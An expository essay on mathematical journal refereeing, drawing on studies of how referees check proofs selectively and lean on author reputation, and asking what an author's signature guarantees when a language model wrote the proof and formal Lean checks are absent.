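# Why trust-based journal refereeing fails for AI-written mathematical proofs

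## Mathematical proofs, journal referees and AI-written papers

Before a mathematics journal publishes a proof, an editor asks a specialist, the referee, to judge whether it is correct and worth publishing. Mathematicians call this refereeing, and most other sciences call it peer review. The practice developed for papers by human authors. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now also write proofs for serious research problems, so a submitted paper may contain an argument that no person devised. This strains refereeing because of how proofs are written and how journals handle them.

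### What a proof leaves out

A proof is an argument that derives a statement, the theorem, from definitions and facts that mathematicians have already established. Euclid's proof, one of the oldest, shows that there are infinitely many primes, which are whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Multiplying together the primes on any finite list and adding 1 gives a number that some prime must divide. That prime cannot be on the list, because dividing the number by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. So every finite list misses a prime.

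Even these few lines omit the proof that some prime divides the result. A beginners' textbook would include it, but a research paper would not. A step that the text does not justify is a gap. This gap is routine, because any mathematician can fill it at once.

Now suppose the author had written that the new number is itself prime. This is true in the first five cases: 2 + 1 = 3, 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 and 2 × 3 × 5 + 1 = 31 are all prime, and so are the next two, 211 and 2,311. It fails in the sixth, because 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which equals 59 × 509. A reader who noticed the error could repair the proof of Euclid's theorem in a line, because 59 is still a prime that was not on the list. But if the author had been trying to prove that infinitely many primes have the form "the first so many primes multiplied together, plus 1", the whole proof would have depended on the same false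 sentence, and the theorem would stay unproved unless someone found a substantially different argument. The sentence is the same in both cases, so a reader has to work out what depends on it.

Research papers do this over dozens of pages, sometimes hundreds. Their authors write for a small circle of specialists, so "by a standard argument" replaces a calculation that these readers could do themselves, and a citation replaces the proof of an entire theorem. Spelling everything out would make papers far longer and bury the idea. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, who studied mathematical refereeing, observe that mathematicians use results from the literature without checking the proofs in detail. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that human proofs are often incomplete, full of tacit assumptions and gaps, and fairly often contain small mistakes.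 Greiffenhagen (2024) notes in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* that anyone can in principle replicate a mathematical paper by reading it, yet mathematicians know that the published literature contains many errors.

### From submission to acceptance

The best account of what happens inside the journals is *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* (Greiffenhagen, 2023). Greiffenhagen interviewed 87 mathematicians who had edited journals and eight people at publishers, and collected 120 quick opinions and 100 technical reports. Of the 111 journals in the sample, 70 ranked in the top quarter, so the account describes leading journals better than minor ones.

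After an author submits a paper, the handling editor first rejects the hopeless cases. One editor rejected 70 to 80 per cent of submissions at this point, another about 5 per cent. At a top journal, the editor then asks one or more senior experts for a "quick opinion" on whether the results, assuming the proofs are correct, matter enough for that journal. Each expert reads the introduction and skims the rest. One editor expected this to take one to five minutes, though another thought an expert needed half an hour to get a really good idea of a paper's significance.

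Journals began using quick opinions in the early 2000s. Submissions had grown but the number of experts had not, and authors were waiting months or even years for rejections that had nothing to do with mistakes. One editor told Greiffenhagen that most rejected papers fail because they are not interesting enough.

Only a paper that passes goes to technical refereeing, where usually one person reads it for correctness. This referee is often younger and less busy than the experts who gave the quick opinions, and quite possibly recommended by them. The work takes several days, or even weeks. One interviewee compared thoroughly checking the details to repeating the experiments in an experimental science, although in practice referees do not go through every line. In a report, the referee points out typos, asks for clarification and suggests changes. The author revises the paper and responds, and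 then the editor, or at many top journals the whole editorial board, decides whether to accept it.

By this time the editors may already have made much of their decision. At some journals a favourable quick opinion effectively means that the paper will be accepted if it is correct, and editors there put the chance of acceptance at 80 to 90 per cent. At others the chance is still below half, and the technical referee also judges importance. These figures are editors' impressions, because Greiffenhagen could not obtain statistics. At both kinds of journal, the quick opinion assumes that the paper is correct. A journal that has all but accepted the paper therefore relies largely on the technical referee to judge whether the theorem is true.

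Mathematics journals usually use single-blind review, in which the referee knows who wrote the paper but the author does not learn who the referee is. Double-blind review would hide the author's name too, but this would be difficult because mathematicians post drafts online long before publication. Several of the experts whose quick opinions Greiffenhagen read had already seen the paper or heard its author lecture. The referee therefore often knows the author's reputation as well as their name.

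Editors described publication as a "stamp of approval", which certifies that experts have checked the paper and also grades it by the journal's standing. Greiffenhagen observes in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* that publication is often only the first step, and that a result gains acceptance as it holds up over time and other mathematicians use it.

### How a language model comes to produce a proof

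A language model is a program that continues a text one small piece (a token) at a time. Its developers train it first on a vast amount of text, including mathematics, and then on problems whose answers a program can score. The second stage makes the model more likely to produce reasoning that ends in a right answer. For research problems, people often run the model as an agent, in a loop with tools such as a literature search and a programming environment. They may run many agents at once, with some proposing ideas and others working them out or looking for errors.

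Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) report in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that in August 2026 a staff member at the AI company Anthropic, who had no mathematical training, asked an unreleased version of its model Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 says that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on one line, and it governs how evenly the primes are spread. The model generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about sixty subagents and wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66 per cent of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of about 42 per cent. Human mathematicians then read the argument and condensed it.

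This kind of condensing, which a model can also do, produces something that looks like any other paper, with a theorem, supporting results, citations and an occasional "standard argument". For refereeing purposes, an AI-written proof is a proof in ordinary mathematical prose whose argument came mainly from a language model, regardless of who polished the sentences.

### Formal proofs and Lean

A formal proof leaves nothing to the reader's goodwill. It is a proof in a precise computer language, and a program can check every inference in it. Most recent formal proofs are in Lean, which Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes as a programming language and proof assistant, and the most popular of its kind among mathematicians. Much of its appeal lies in Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that people have already formalised. A very small piece of Lean looks like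 this:

`theorem swap (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

The statement, between the last single colon and `:=`, is that two whole numbers give the same sum in either order. The proof comes after `:=`, and here it just cites a fact already in Lean's library. A small trusted component called the kernel checks the proof, and Lean would reject the line if the proof did not establish the statement. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that every proof has to pass the kernel, and that Lean's developers also recommend running several independent checkers in case one has a bug. Lean does not accept "it is easy to see" in place of a proof. A person still has to judge whether the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper.

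### What AI can prove in December 2026

All of this applies to strong models too. On 8 September 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids such as water and air, can break down in finite time under a smooth outside force. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, about ten thousand agents found the proof in 88 hours, and translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17. Earlier that month Anthropic had published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The argument was a human one from the 1990s, but the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had been formalising a proof of the same theorem for some time. Buzzard conceded that Anthropic had finished first in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog.

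On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, developed with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. The volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library spent a day compiling the code and running independent checkers on it. They certified both the statement and the proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On the day of the release, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. Williams (2026) remarks in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this result would have been huge news on any other day.

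AI is also solving the less famous problems that are more typical of journal submissions. Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell, reports in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 proved a fairly well-known conjecture about waiting lines in a single attempt. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five colleagues, all specialists in formal proof, call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". Even when most of the proofs are right, referees still have to find the ones that are wrong.

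### Who understands the proof

Two papers that look alike can come from very different people, and this difference matters more for refereeing than how much of the text a machine wrote.

Some authors who use AI to produce a proof also understand it. Harlev solved a significant open problem in queueing theory with AI, verified the proof, and then spent three weeks reworking it with an advisor until the argument flowed naturally and the new ideas stood out. Such an author can explain to a referee why a step holds, so most of what referees assume about an author is still true.

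Sometimes a person or company puts their name on a proof that they do not fully understand. They may have read it and found it convincing, or may have read only parts. Outsiders can hardly tell how often this happens. Gusev and Bernal Neira came close to this position and were open about it. They set agents to work on optimisation theory and physical science, and within weeks had a mass of notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs that they estimated would take months to review. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but concede that they may lack the ability as well as the time to check some of the rest. They released everything as it stood, without claiming that all of it was correct. If they had sent the unread drafts to journals under their own names, a referee would probably have noticed nothing odd. They point out that every publication system assumes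 that the author has checked the work first and that the reviewer takes a second look.

Sometimes nobody yet understands the proof. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came without a written paper and ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. Alpöge attempted a readable version but called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) relates in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Two days after the release, the German news site KIberblick reported in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) that the proof was certified and that no one had understood it. De Toffoli and Duede would not call it a proof at all, because on their definition a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. That is a serious position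 about what mathematics is for, but it does not affect the truth of the theorem, which the Lean check settles.

Human experts can eventually come to understand an AI-written proof that no one understood at first. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis that experts, unusually, already understood by October. But a referee has to rely on whatever understanding exists when the paper arrives.

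The Riemann proof was checked in Lean, but many AI-written papers have no such check. According to figures in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), more than half of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came without Lean code. For those papers, journal refereeing is the main safeguard. When a language model wrote the proof and perhaps no person understands it, how strong is a referee's approval as evidence that the theorem is true, and what could replace the trust in the author that refereeing used to rely on?

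## How referees decide which parts of a proof to check

The value of a referee's approval depends on how carefully the referee read the proof. Journals don't publish a record of that reading, so nobody can tell from a printed paper whether its referee worked through every lemma (a smaller result used to prove the theorem) or stopped after the introduction. For a long time, mathematicians had little besides anecdotes about how referees work. *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) quotes the mathematician Joseph Auslander, who had heard plenty of gossip about refereeing but knew of no systematic study.

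### Who has studied refereeing, and how

In March 2009, Geist and colleagues sent five questions to 27 journal editors, nine each at what they judged to be top, middle and lower-level journals. Thirteen replied, and eleven answered the question about checking. Six thought that a referee should check all the proofs in detail, five thought that checking some was enough, and nobody said that a referee need not check any. One of the six added that in practice they were happy to find a referee who checked some. On average, the editors estimated that 52.3 per cent of referees do a good job of checking correctness. The average was 61.3 per cent at the top journals and 42.5 per cent at the middle ones. These figures are imprecise, since only four editors replied from each of those two levels and all of them were guessing.

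Editors see a referee's report but not how the referee read the paper, so other researchers asked mathematicians about their own habits. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, interviewed nine successful researchers at one American university about the published proofs they read. Mejia-Ramos and Weber (2014) then surveyed 118 mathematicians in leading American departments, 54 of whom, according to Greiffenhagen, described their refereeing. Their answers differed a good deal, for example over whether they check every detail and whether they trust certain authors. Greiffenhagen also summarises two papers by Andersen (2017, 2020), based on interviews with seven mathematicians. These mathematicians typically did not check every detail. They compared a paper's results with what they already knew, and went into detail where something surprised them.

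Greiffenhagen's own study, with 95 interviews, is by far the largest. The 100 technical reports are the closest thing we have to direct evidence, because the referees wrote them for an editor rather than a sociologist. But they are still a selection, since Greiffenhagen had no access to journal archives and depended on what the interviewees were willing to share.

Almost all the other evidence is self-report, and a dispute over a much simpler question shows why that is a weakness. Mathematicians often say that they skim a proof for its main idea before reading the parts closely. Inglis and Alcock tracked the eye movements of mathematicians who were judging proofs and found no sign of this initial skim. Weber and Mejia-Ramos reanalysed the same data and found frequent skimming. Inglis and Alcock (2013), in *Skimming*, replied that the reanalysis rested on an invalid assumption. Researchers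 with eye-tracking data could not agree on whether people skim, so a referee's recollection of six weeks with a difficult paper deserves some caution. Dreher and Heinze (2018) also describe the research on how mathematicians validate proofs as mostly exploratory, with fairly small samples.

Even so, the four studies of refereeing agree that some referees check the whole proof, while many check only the parts they choose.

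### From the skeleton to the report

Many of the people Greiffenhagen interviewed began by saying that they would not read the paper line by line. One said that a line-by-line reader would not see the wood for the trees. The referee first looks for the structure of the proof. The theorem might follow from two propositions, say, with one resting on three lemmas and the other on a known result. For each of these steps, the referee asks whether they would know how to carry it out. Sometimes the usual techniques would be enough, but where the referee has no idea how they would do it, that step must contain the new mathematics.

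Referees read every line of a proof's key steps, where a specialist expects the main difficulty, and may spend a long time locating exactly what is new. They often know roughly where these steps are before they open the paper, because they have worked on the problem themselves and remember where they got stuck. One interviewee would open a 70-page paper on a well-known question at page 37, because that was where "the action has to be".

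Referees check most of the remaining pages only for plausibility. They accept a step because it looks like something standard methods would prove, without working it out. One interviewee who had recently refereed a 34-page paper read the first part with great care, found it excellent, and simply believed the second part. Another said that older mathematicians don't read a lemma's proof if they can see how to prove it themselves. If a referee really could prove the lemma, then it is true, and a slip in the printed proof does no harm to the theorem. But referees usually haven't written out their own proof either, and rely on a feeling, trained by experience, that one exists.

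Which steps a referee checks therefore depends largely on what makes them suspicious. One warning sign is a lemma that does not fit with what the referee knows from other papers in the area. Another is a result that seems too strong for the methods used to prove it. Suppose an author claims to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and the argument uses nothing about the primes except roughly how common they are. One can easily construct a set of numbers that are about as common as the primes but all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The sum of any two of them leaves a remainder of 2, so no multiple of 4 is the sum of two numbers in the set. The author's argument would apply equally well to this set, where the conclusion is false. A specialist who knows this can reject the proof before finding the error.

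The writing can raise suspicion too. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees watches for a point where the write-up suddenly becomes a little lackadaisical and the level of detail changes, and would want to check every word from there on.

Referees also test statements on examples. Weber and Mejia-Ramos recall an earlier study in which Weber watched eight mathematicians decide whether arguments were correct. When the mathematicians could not see why a statement followed, they often tried it on carefully chosen examples and accepted it if it held. *How to referee a math paper* (Rowland, 2024) recommends examples for a different reason. Rowland has refereed more than 90 papers and seen quite a few false theorems in them. The error was generally in the statement, which differed from what the author meant, rather than in the proof. Working out an example exposes this kind of error sooner than reading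 the proof carefully does.

By now the referee has a list of places where they could not get from one line to the next. According to Greiffenhagen, referees very rarely find a mistake that invalidates the result, and much more often find a gap. Sometimes the author has left out details that the referee could supply with enough patience. Other gaps the referee cannot fill, and then it may be unclear whether the author or the referee is at fault. One referee wrote that a proof had a gap and that they did not know how serious it was. Another came back to a revised paper and could no longer see why they had objected.

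The blog post *The Psychology of Peer Review* describes a paper whose main theorem lacked a necessary condition, although the proof used the condition openly. The referee constructed a counterexample to the theorem as printed, and the journal rejected the paper. The post argues that a better referee would have asked what the authors were trying to do and suggested adding the condition. Most mathematicians would probably agree. A referee who reads this charitably treats the printed text as an imperfect record of an argument in the author's head.

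Referees vary widely in what they write about correctness. In Greiffenhagen's collection of reports, some certify that everything is right, some say only that they found no mistakes, and some admit that they did not check every detail but are comfortable with the overall structure. Their later exchange with the author can matter more than their reading of the proof. When Nick Katz refereed Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, he exposed the flaw by asking Wiles about a step he could not follow.

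### How long it takes, and why one person usually does it

Greiffenhagen's interviewees estimated that they spend eight to ten hours on an average paper, or one to two working days, but one thought 50 hours was not unusual, and another remembered doing nothing else for about six weeks. The editors who answered Geist and colleagues expected referees to spend anywhere from 5 to 80 hours on correctness alone, and several refused to give a number because papers differ so much. They allowed about 14 weeks for a 20-page paper, so referees presumably aren't working on the paper for most of that time.

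Eight to ten hours is not much time to check a proof, though it is more than the two to six hours that studies cited by Greiffenhagen give for other disciplines. Ten hours on a 34-page paper is less than 18 minutes a page, and that has to cover working out the proof's structure, thinking about the key steps and writing the report. The authors may have spent months or years on the same pages. A referee cannot check everything in that time, although six out of eleven editors would like that.

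The same shortage explains why a journal usually asks only one technical referee. Editors told Greiffenhagen that checking a proof takes too much effort to do twice, and that the people who can do it already get more than their fair share of requests. For some papers, perhaps five people in the world could follow all the details. Editors also regard correctness as objective, so they think a second competent reader should reach the same answer, though they expect experts to disagree about importance. Some will even ask an author to name somebody who has read the paper closely, but they would never ask an author to name somebody to judge its significance. Top journals do ask for more reports on especially noteworthy results, and a paper that combines methods from several fields may need a referee from each.

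One referee may be enough if that referee reads everything. One is less likely to be enough if the referee reads selectively, because a second might have doubted a step that the first thought obvious. According to Geist and colleagues, editors can partly make up for this because they often know the referee personally and can infer more from the report than it states. But this helps only if the editor acts on what they infer. Editors admitted to Greiffenhagen that they sometimes receive a report that is too sketchy or comments on only the first half of the paper. By then they have kept the author waiting so long that they may accept the paper anyway. One said that most of the time they "grudgingly publish the paper as is".

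### How the author's record changes the reading

Referees cannot check everything, and the author's name is the easiest guide for deciding how much to check. One editor told Geist and colleagues that some papers need almost no checking. The results might come from a seminar whose members had already gone through them, the paper might be too weak to bother with, or the author might be well known, in which case it was the author's concern to submit a correct paper. The same editor insisted on checking all the procedures when good results came from somebody less known.

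Geist and colleagues reproduce an interview by Eva Müller-Hill in which a mathematician imagines refereeing a 50-page paper by someone famous. The referee starts out thinking the paper is probably all right, then meets a step that seems plausible but not certain, and wonders whether the problem is their own ignorance. They have other work to do, so they end up believing the step and tell themselves that the author is responsible for it because the author is publishing it.

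Referees are more skeptical of newcomers. Editors told Greiffenhagen that because recent doctoral graduates have no track record, the referee has to ask whether the paper even looks like something that could prove such a theorem. A referee who knows an author as a strong expert in one part of a subject will also look harder at the pages outside it. Some authors are known for sloppy papers, and an expert who gives a quick opinion may warn the editor about them. Referees are therefore fairly discriminating in how they trust authors. One editor said that refereeing would break down if every paper had to meet the standard applied to a new PhD.

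Experiments give these accounts some support, though none studied actual refereeing. In one described by Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos in *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, 190 research mathematicians rated how persuasive an argument was on a scale from 0 to 100. The half who were told that it came from a textbook by the eminent mathematician J. E. Littlewood rated it more than 17 points higher on average. However, the argument was not a proof, and Littlewood's name made no difference when the experimenters used real proofs. They suspected that those proofs had been too simple for anyone to need to rely on his name.

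In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) gave nine mathematicians three undergraduate-level proofs with some steps missing, and said that a colleague had presented them in a lecture. They then showed the same texts again as a student's work. Most of the mathematicians accepted a proof from the colleague and were more critical of it when it came from the student. One said that they had read the colleague's version on the assumption that it would be correct and good. Part of the difference is sensible marking, since a student has to show that they understand a step and a colleague does not. But referees similarly read a missing step as brevity when they trust the author and as a possible gap when they don't.

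### Why mathematicians defend the practice

Every editor whom Greiffenhagen interviewed put the main responsibility for correctness on the author, because the author knows the paper far better than anyone else does. One editor put the difference at several orders of magnitude, and a referee with ten hours to spare will not come to know the paper as well. By submitting the paper, the author implicitly vouches that they understand the proof, have checked it and will answer for its errors. Some interviewees had met younger mathematicians who were unsure of a result and hoped that the journal would settle the matter. The interviewees found this unacceptable, and one asked who else could vouch for a result if the author would not.

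Under the American Mathematical Society's guidelines for editors, a referee need only be reasonably convinced that a proof is correct. One editor held the author 100 per cent responsible and the referee another 85, knowing that the percentages did not add up.

Rowland thinks referees should do much less of the checking. After submitting most of those 90-odd reports, Rowland felt they had done a bad job, because they could not certify a complex argument in the few hours available. Rowland eventually decided that authors did not need certification, since they have years of training in checking proofs. Authors are poor judges of how their paper reads to a stranger, and a referee can help with that. This is very sensible advice for improving papers, but it also means that in many cases only the author will have checked the proof by the time it appears.

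Mathematicians can live with this partly because they expect to find the remaining errors later. People who want to use a theorem or prove it another way read with a purpose that a referee lacks, and Greiffenhagen was told that this is how mistakes typically come to light. Authors often find the mistakes themselves. One interviewee was checking the galley proofs of a paper for *Inventiones Mathematicae*, a leading journal, when they noticed a serious mistake that the referee had missed. They withdrew the paper, and two years later somebody else proved the result. Another interviewee was listening to a doctoral student explain a finished thesis at the blackboard and realised that the result could not be true. The student's own calculations were correct, but they relied on a published paper that contained a mistake.

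The rules for the Millennium Prizes, million-dollar awards for solving famous problems, reflect the same attitude. They require publication in a refereed journal, followed by at least two years' wait and general acceptance among mathematicians. Some mathematicians go further and argue that journals need not check correctness at all, because people will soon find the errors in papers that matter and nobody will be misled by the rest. Most of Greiffenhagen's interviewees disagreed. They thought refereeing "adds a bit of certainty", and several would not let a paper rely on results that no journal had yet accepted.

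### Nathanson's complaint

The mathematician Melvyn Nathanson took a much harsher view in a 2008 opinion piece, which Geist and colleagues quote: "Many (I think most) papers in most refereed journals are not refereed." He wrote that somebody looks at the paper, reads the introduction and the theorems, glances at the proofs and recommends publication if everything seems all right. Nathanson often found mistakes in published articles, and he didn't think it mattered whether they could be repaired. He considered the literature unreliable because it rested on a web of half-proved theorems, and a few "bosses" in each field said which of them to believe.

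Nobody has counted, so the "most" is one experienced reader's impression. The editors guessed, on average, that about half of referees do a good job, which is the closest thing to a figure but is also an impression. Some editors agree with Nathanson about lower-level journals. One told Greiffenhagen that refereeing there is almost non-existent, although another thought it could be better than at top journals, because lower-level journals ask less sought-after people who have more time.

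The refereeing Nathanson describes is also uncomfortably close to a practice other mathematicians describe with approval, in which the referee skips most of the proof too. The difference is whether the referee finds the key steps and works through them. An editor may well receive the same sentence from a referee who has done this, and so tested the part of the argument that seemed most likely to fail, as from one who has glanced evenly over the whole paper and tested nothing.

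Corfield (2008) soon replied to Nathanson's article, worrying less about mistakes in general than about heavily used results that rest on a single line of argument. Corfield thought that heavy use gives these results some protection, because the more people use a result, the more of them study its proof to see what else they can get from it, and the more likely they are to notice a flaw.

Later readers are more likely to catch a mistake the referee missed if they borrow ideas from a proof than if they only cite the theorem. All nine mathematicians interviewed by Weber and Mejia-Ramos said they read published proofs for ideas to use in their own work, and it is hard to borrow a technique without understanding it. But a mathematician can cite a theorem without reading its proof. Two of the nine said they assume a published proof is correct and do not read it to find out. In the larger survey,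 Weber and colleagues report, 72 per cent of respondents agreed that it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof correct because it had appeared in an academic journal. People who use theorems this way are relying on the referee, so their use of a theorem is little reason for the referee to skip checking its proof. A mistake may spread through several papers before anyone looks, or remain unnoticed in a paper that no one uses.

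### What the procedure assumes about the author

Referees seldom say what they take for granted about authors, perhaps because they are authors themselves. Neylon, Roberts and Wilson, in *Results of a Worldwide Survey of Mathematicians on Journal Reform*, found that 93 per cent of their respondents had written a paper in the previous three years and 86 per cent had refereed one, though they could not tell how representative these people were. When a referee pictures the author of a proof, they picture someone who works much as they do. Selective checking depends on that picture in at least seven ways:

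1. The author understands the argument. Each step is in the paper because somebody saw why it holds.
2. The author has already checked the proof, including the routine steps that they left out. A referee can afford to find a step merely plausible because someone competent has done the work in full.
3. The author's earlier papers are a guide to this one, at least within the same area. Without this, a referee would have no reason to read a known author more lightly than a newcomer.
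4. The author has something to lose. A serious error would damage their reputation, so they have been careful, and they will deal with any error that turns up later.
5. Mistakes lie where the mathematics is difficult. An author who can handle the key steps is unlikely to go wrong in the easy ones, which is why the referee spends the ten hours on the key steps.
6. Trouble shows in the writing. An author who is unsure of a step tends to become vague or to change the level of detail, and a fluent, technically exact passage is some evidence that its author knew what they were doing.
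7. A real argument lies behind the text, and the author can supply it. When the referee marks a gap and asks about it, the answer will come from someone who either knows why the step holds or will discover, in trying to explain it, that it does not.

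## What an author's name guarantees

Referees base many of their assumptions about an author on the name on the paper and on the fact that somebody was willing to put it there. An author who signs a paper vouches for it. Vouching combines three things, and when a language model writes the proof, some of them can be present without the others.

An author's name on a proof is evidence of competence, because the referee may know what else that person has proved. It also implies that the author has checked this proof and found it sound, and it exposes the author to blame if the proof fails. Mathematicians rarely had to separate competence, checking and blame, because a competent author normally checked the proof and took the blame for errors, but any of the three can be missing. A brilliant mathematician may be too busy to check, a careful beginner may go through every line and still miss an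 error, and someone who understood nothing can still take the blame.

### What mathematicians read into a signature

An author's strong record can substitute for a great deal of reading. Geist and colleagues quote the mathematician Thomas Hales on a fundamental theorem by Almgren, whose proof is 1,728 pages long and took more than a decade to write. Hales said he would feel very fortunate to get through it in a year, and wondered whether the "stellar reputations of the author and editors" were enough to justify citing it.

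The implied claim to have checked a proof matters most where the text leaves something out. Geist and colleagues, following the philosopher Don Fallis, distinguish two kinds of omission. Often an author has worked out the details of a step and omitted them for brevity, but sometimes the author never tried to verify the step directly, which Fallis calls an untraversed gap. Mathematicians tolerate some untraversed gaps, but either kind of omission may appear in the text as "by a standard argument", so only the author knows whether anyone has checked the step.

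Editors hold the author responsible first for an error, but a single honest mistake seems to do a mathematician fairly little harm. Greiffenhagen mentions that Lecat identified 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians in 1935. In 1910 Max Dehn published an argument for a result about three-dimensional spaces. Other mathematicians relied on the result until 1929, when Hellmuth Kneser found a significant gap, and nobody proved it until 1957. It is still named after Dehn. De Toffoli (2020), in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, thinks Dehn was plausibly justified in believing he had a proof, because he had shown his argument to competent people and they had accepted it. De Toffoli contrasts him with a reckless mathematician who never submits a bogus proof to outside scrutiny.

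Repeated errors harm an author more than a single error does, because editors and referees remember them at the next submission. The threat of this harm therefore works best on people who expect to submit more papers under the same name.

### Two reasons to take someone's word

Philosophers call it testimony when someone believes a claim because another person has asserted it. Geist and colleagues describe a long dispute about when this is reasonable. Reductionists, following David Hume, want positive evidence that the speaker is trustworthy. Their opponents, following Thomas Reid, think a hearer may believe what people say unless there is a special reason not to. Reid's view is easiest to accept for simple matters on which nobody has a motive to deceive. An author whose paper may win them a job does have a motive, and referees mostly take Hume's approach and want to know what the author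 has proved before.

If testimony is only evidence, an author's word is much like a thermometer reading and deserves as much belief as the author's past accuracy warrants. The philosopher Richard Moran has defended a different view, the assurance view, on which telling someone something means guaranteeing that it is true and taking responsibility for it, which even an accurate thermometer cannot do. If the claim turns out to be false, the hearer has a right to complain.

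The mathematician whom Eva Müller-Hill interviewed reasoned in both ways. When asked about Jones, a fictitious world-famous expert whose published theorem later turned out to be wrong, the mathematician answered with evidence. Jones would be teaching somewhere like Harvard, and a highly regarded journal would have looked for good referees, so the theorem had very likely been correct. For the famous author's 50-page paper, the same person relied on the author's responsibility instead. That responsibility is weak evidence for a doubtful step, because an author's willingness to take the blame makes the step more likely to be true only if it also made the author check more carefully.

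According to De Toffoli, a mathematician who vouches for a result must be able, not just willing, to share an argument for it, respond to challenges, and abandon a step that they cannot defend. They deserve blame if the result is wrong and they have no good excuse.

### What a language model can offer

A language model can be a very good source of evidence, because a tester can run the same model on a thousand problems, score the results and publish the error rate, which nobody can do with a professor.

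An AI model cannot give an assurance that its proof is correct. It may output the sentence "I have verified every step", but it has no job to lose if the sentence is false, and no later papers for colleagues to doubt. Developers penalise wrong answers in training, but that penalty shaped the model before anyone asked it for this proof. A human author worries about the current proof, and may recheck a lemma the night before submission because something about it still feels wrong.

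*The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025) quotes Kevin Buzzard, who felt far less motivated to read an AI-written paper properly because it came from "something who believed that what they are writing is plausible" rather than from an author who believed it was true. Whatever a model believes, its raw output gives a referee less reason to trust a doubtful step. In a human paper, the referee can infer that someone who would look foolish if the step failed decided to leave it in. The referee can't infer this from raw model output, because nobody has made that decision.

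### What remains when a person signs

If the author used AI and then mastered the proof, as Harlev did, most of the guarantee still holds. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Idrissi (2026) describes a similar routine. Idrissi gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them to find what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically without them. The models' objections often save time, but Idrissi does not treat their agreement as settling whether the argument is correct. An author who works like this has checked the proof in the sense that a referee cares about, even if the proof originally came from AI.

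Even so, a paper is now weaker evidence of its author's competence than it used to be. Saunders (2026), in *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?*, quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt's observation that institutions have relied on the same signal for mathematical progress and mathematical expertise. If a model found the proof, publishing it does not show that the author could have found it, so readers have less reason to trust the author's next paper. Saunders also points out that whoever had spent months on a piece of work usually knew better than anyone where it was weak. An author who receives a finished proof in an afternoon has to look for its weak points deliberately afterwards.

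Suppose the person who signs a paper cannot follow its proof. Their record is little evidence that the proof is correct, because they did not do the work. They also cannot honestly claim to have checked it. At most they can report that other people or models checked it, or that the model that wrote it has usually been right. Their name then guarantees only that someone can be blamed if the proof is wrong. Unless they disclose that they cannot follow it, the referee will go on trusting them because of their other papers.

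De Toffoli imagines a mathematician, Gianna, in a rather similar position. Gianna forms mathematical beliefs through an extremely reliable mechanism, but nobody, including her, can inspect it, and she can't produce arguments for what she believes. Although Gianna might be more reliable than everyone else, De Toffoli denies that her beliefs are mathematically justified, because nobody can detect and correct her errors.

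An AI-written paper improves on Gianna's case because it contains an argument that experts can check for mistakes. But the person who signs it is hardly better off than Gianna, because if a referee asks why a step holds, they can only go back to the model. By De Toffoli's standard, they do not have the argument, even though they have a copy of the text.

A referee who passes a step because it looks routine is relying on the author's testimony that the work was done. Pantsar argues in *Ethical guidelines for AI use in mathematical research* that not knowing how an AI produced a proof does limited harm, because mathematicians assess a proof by its logical validity and know very little about the thinking behind human proofs either. This argument is sound for the systems Pantsar was discussing, in which a rule-based program checks the deductive steps, and it would be sound for a referee who worked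 through every line. It fails for the steps that a referee takes on trust.

When nobody yet understands a proof, no human can claim to have checked it. This did little harm in the case of the Riemann hypothesis, because other mathematicians could rely on the Lean check instead of Alpöge's word. For an AI-written proof in ordinary prose with no formal version, the referee can rely only on the model's track record and on what the person who signed the paper stands to lose.

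### What the rules ask of authors

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals in many fields, addressed part of this in a position statement three years before AI was proving famous conjectures. COPE (2023) held that AI tools cannot be authors because they "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". They also cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements. Human authors may use the tools but must disclose how, and are fully responsible for whatever the tools produce. The American Mathematical Society adopted this statement in its *Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

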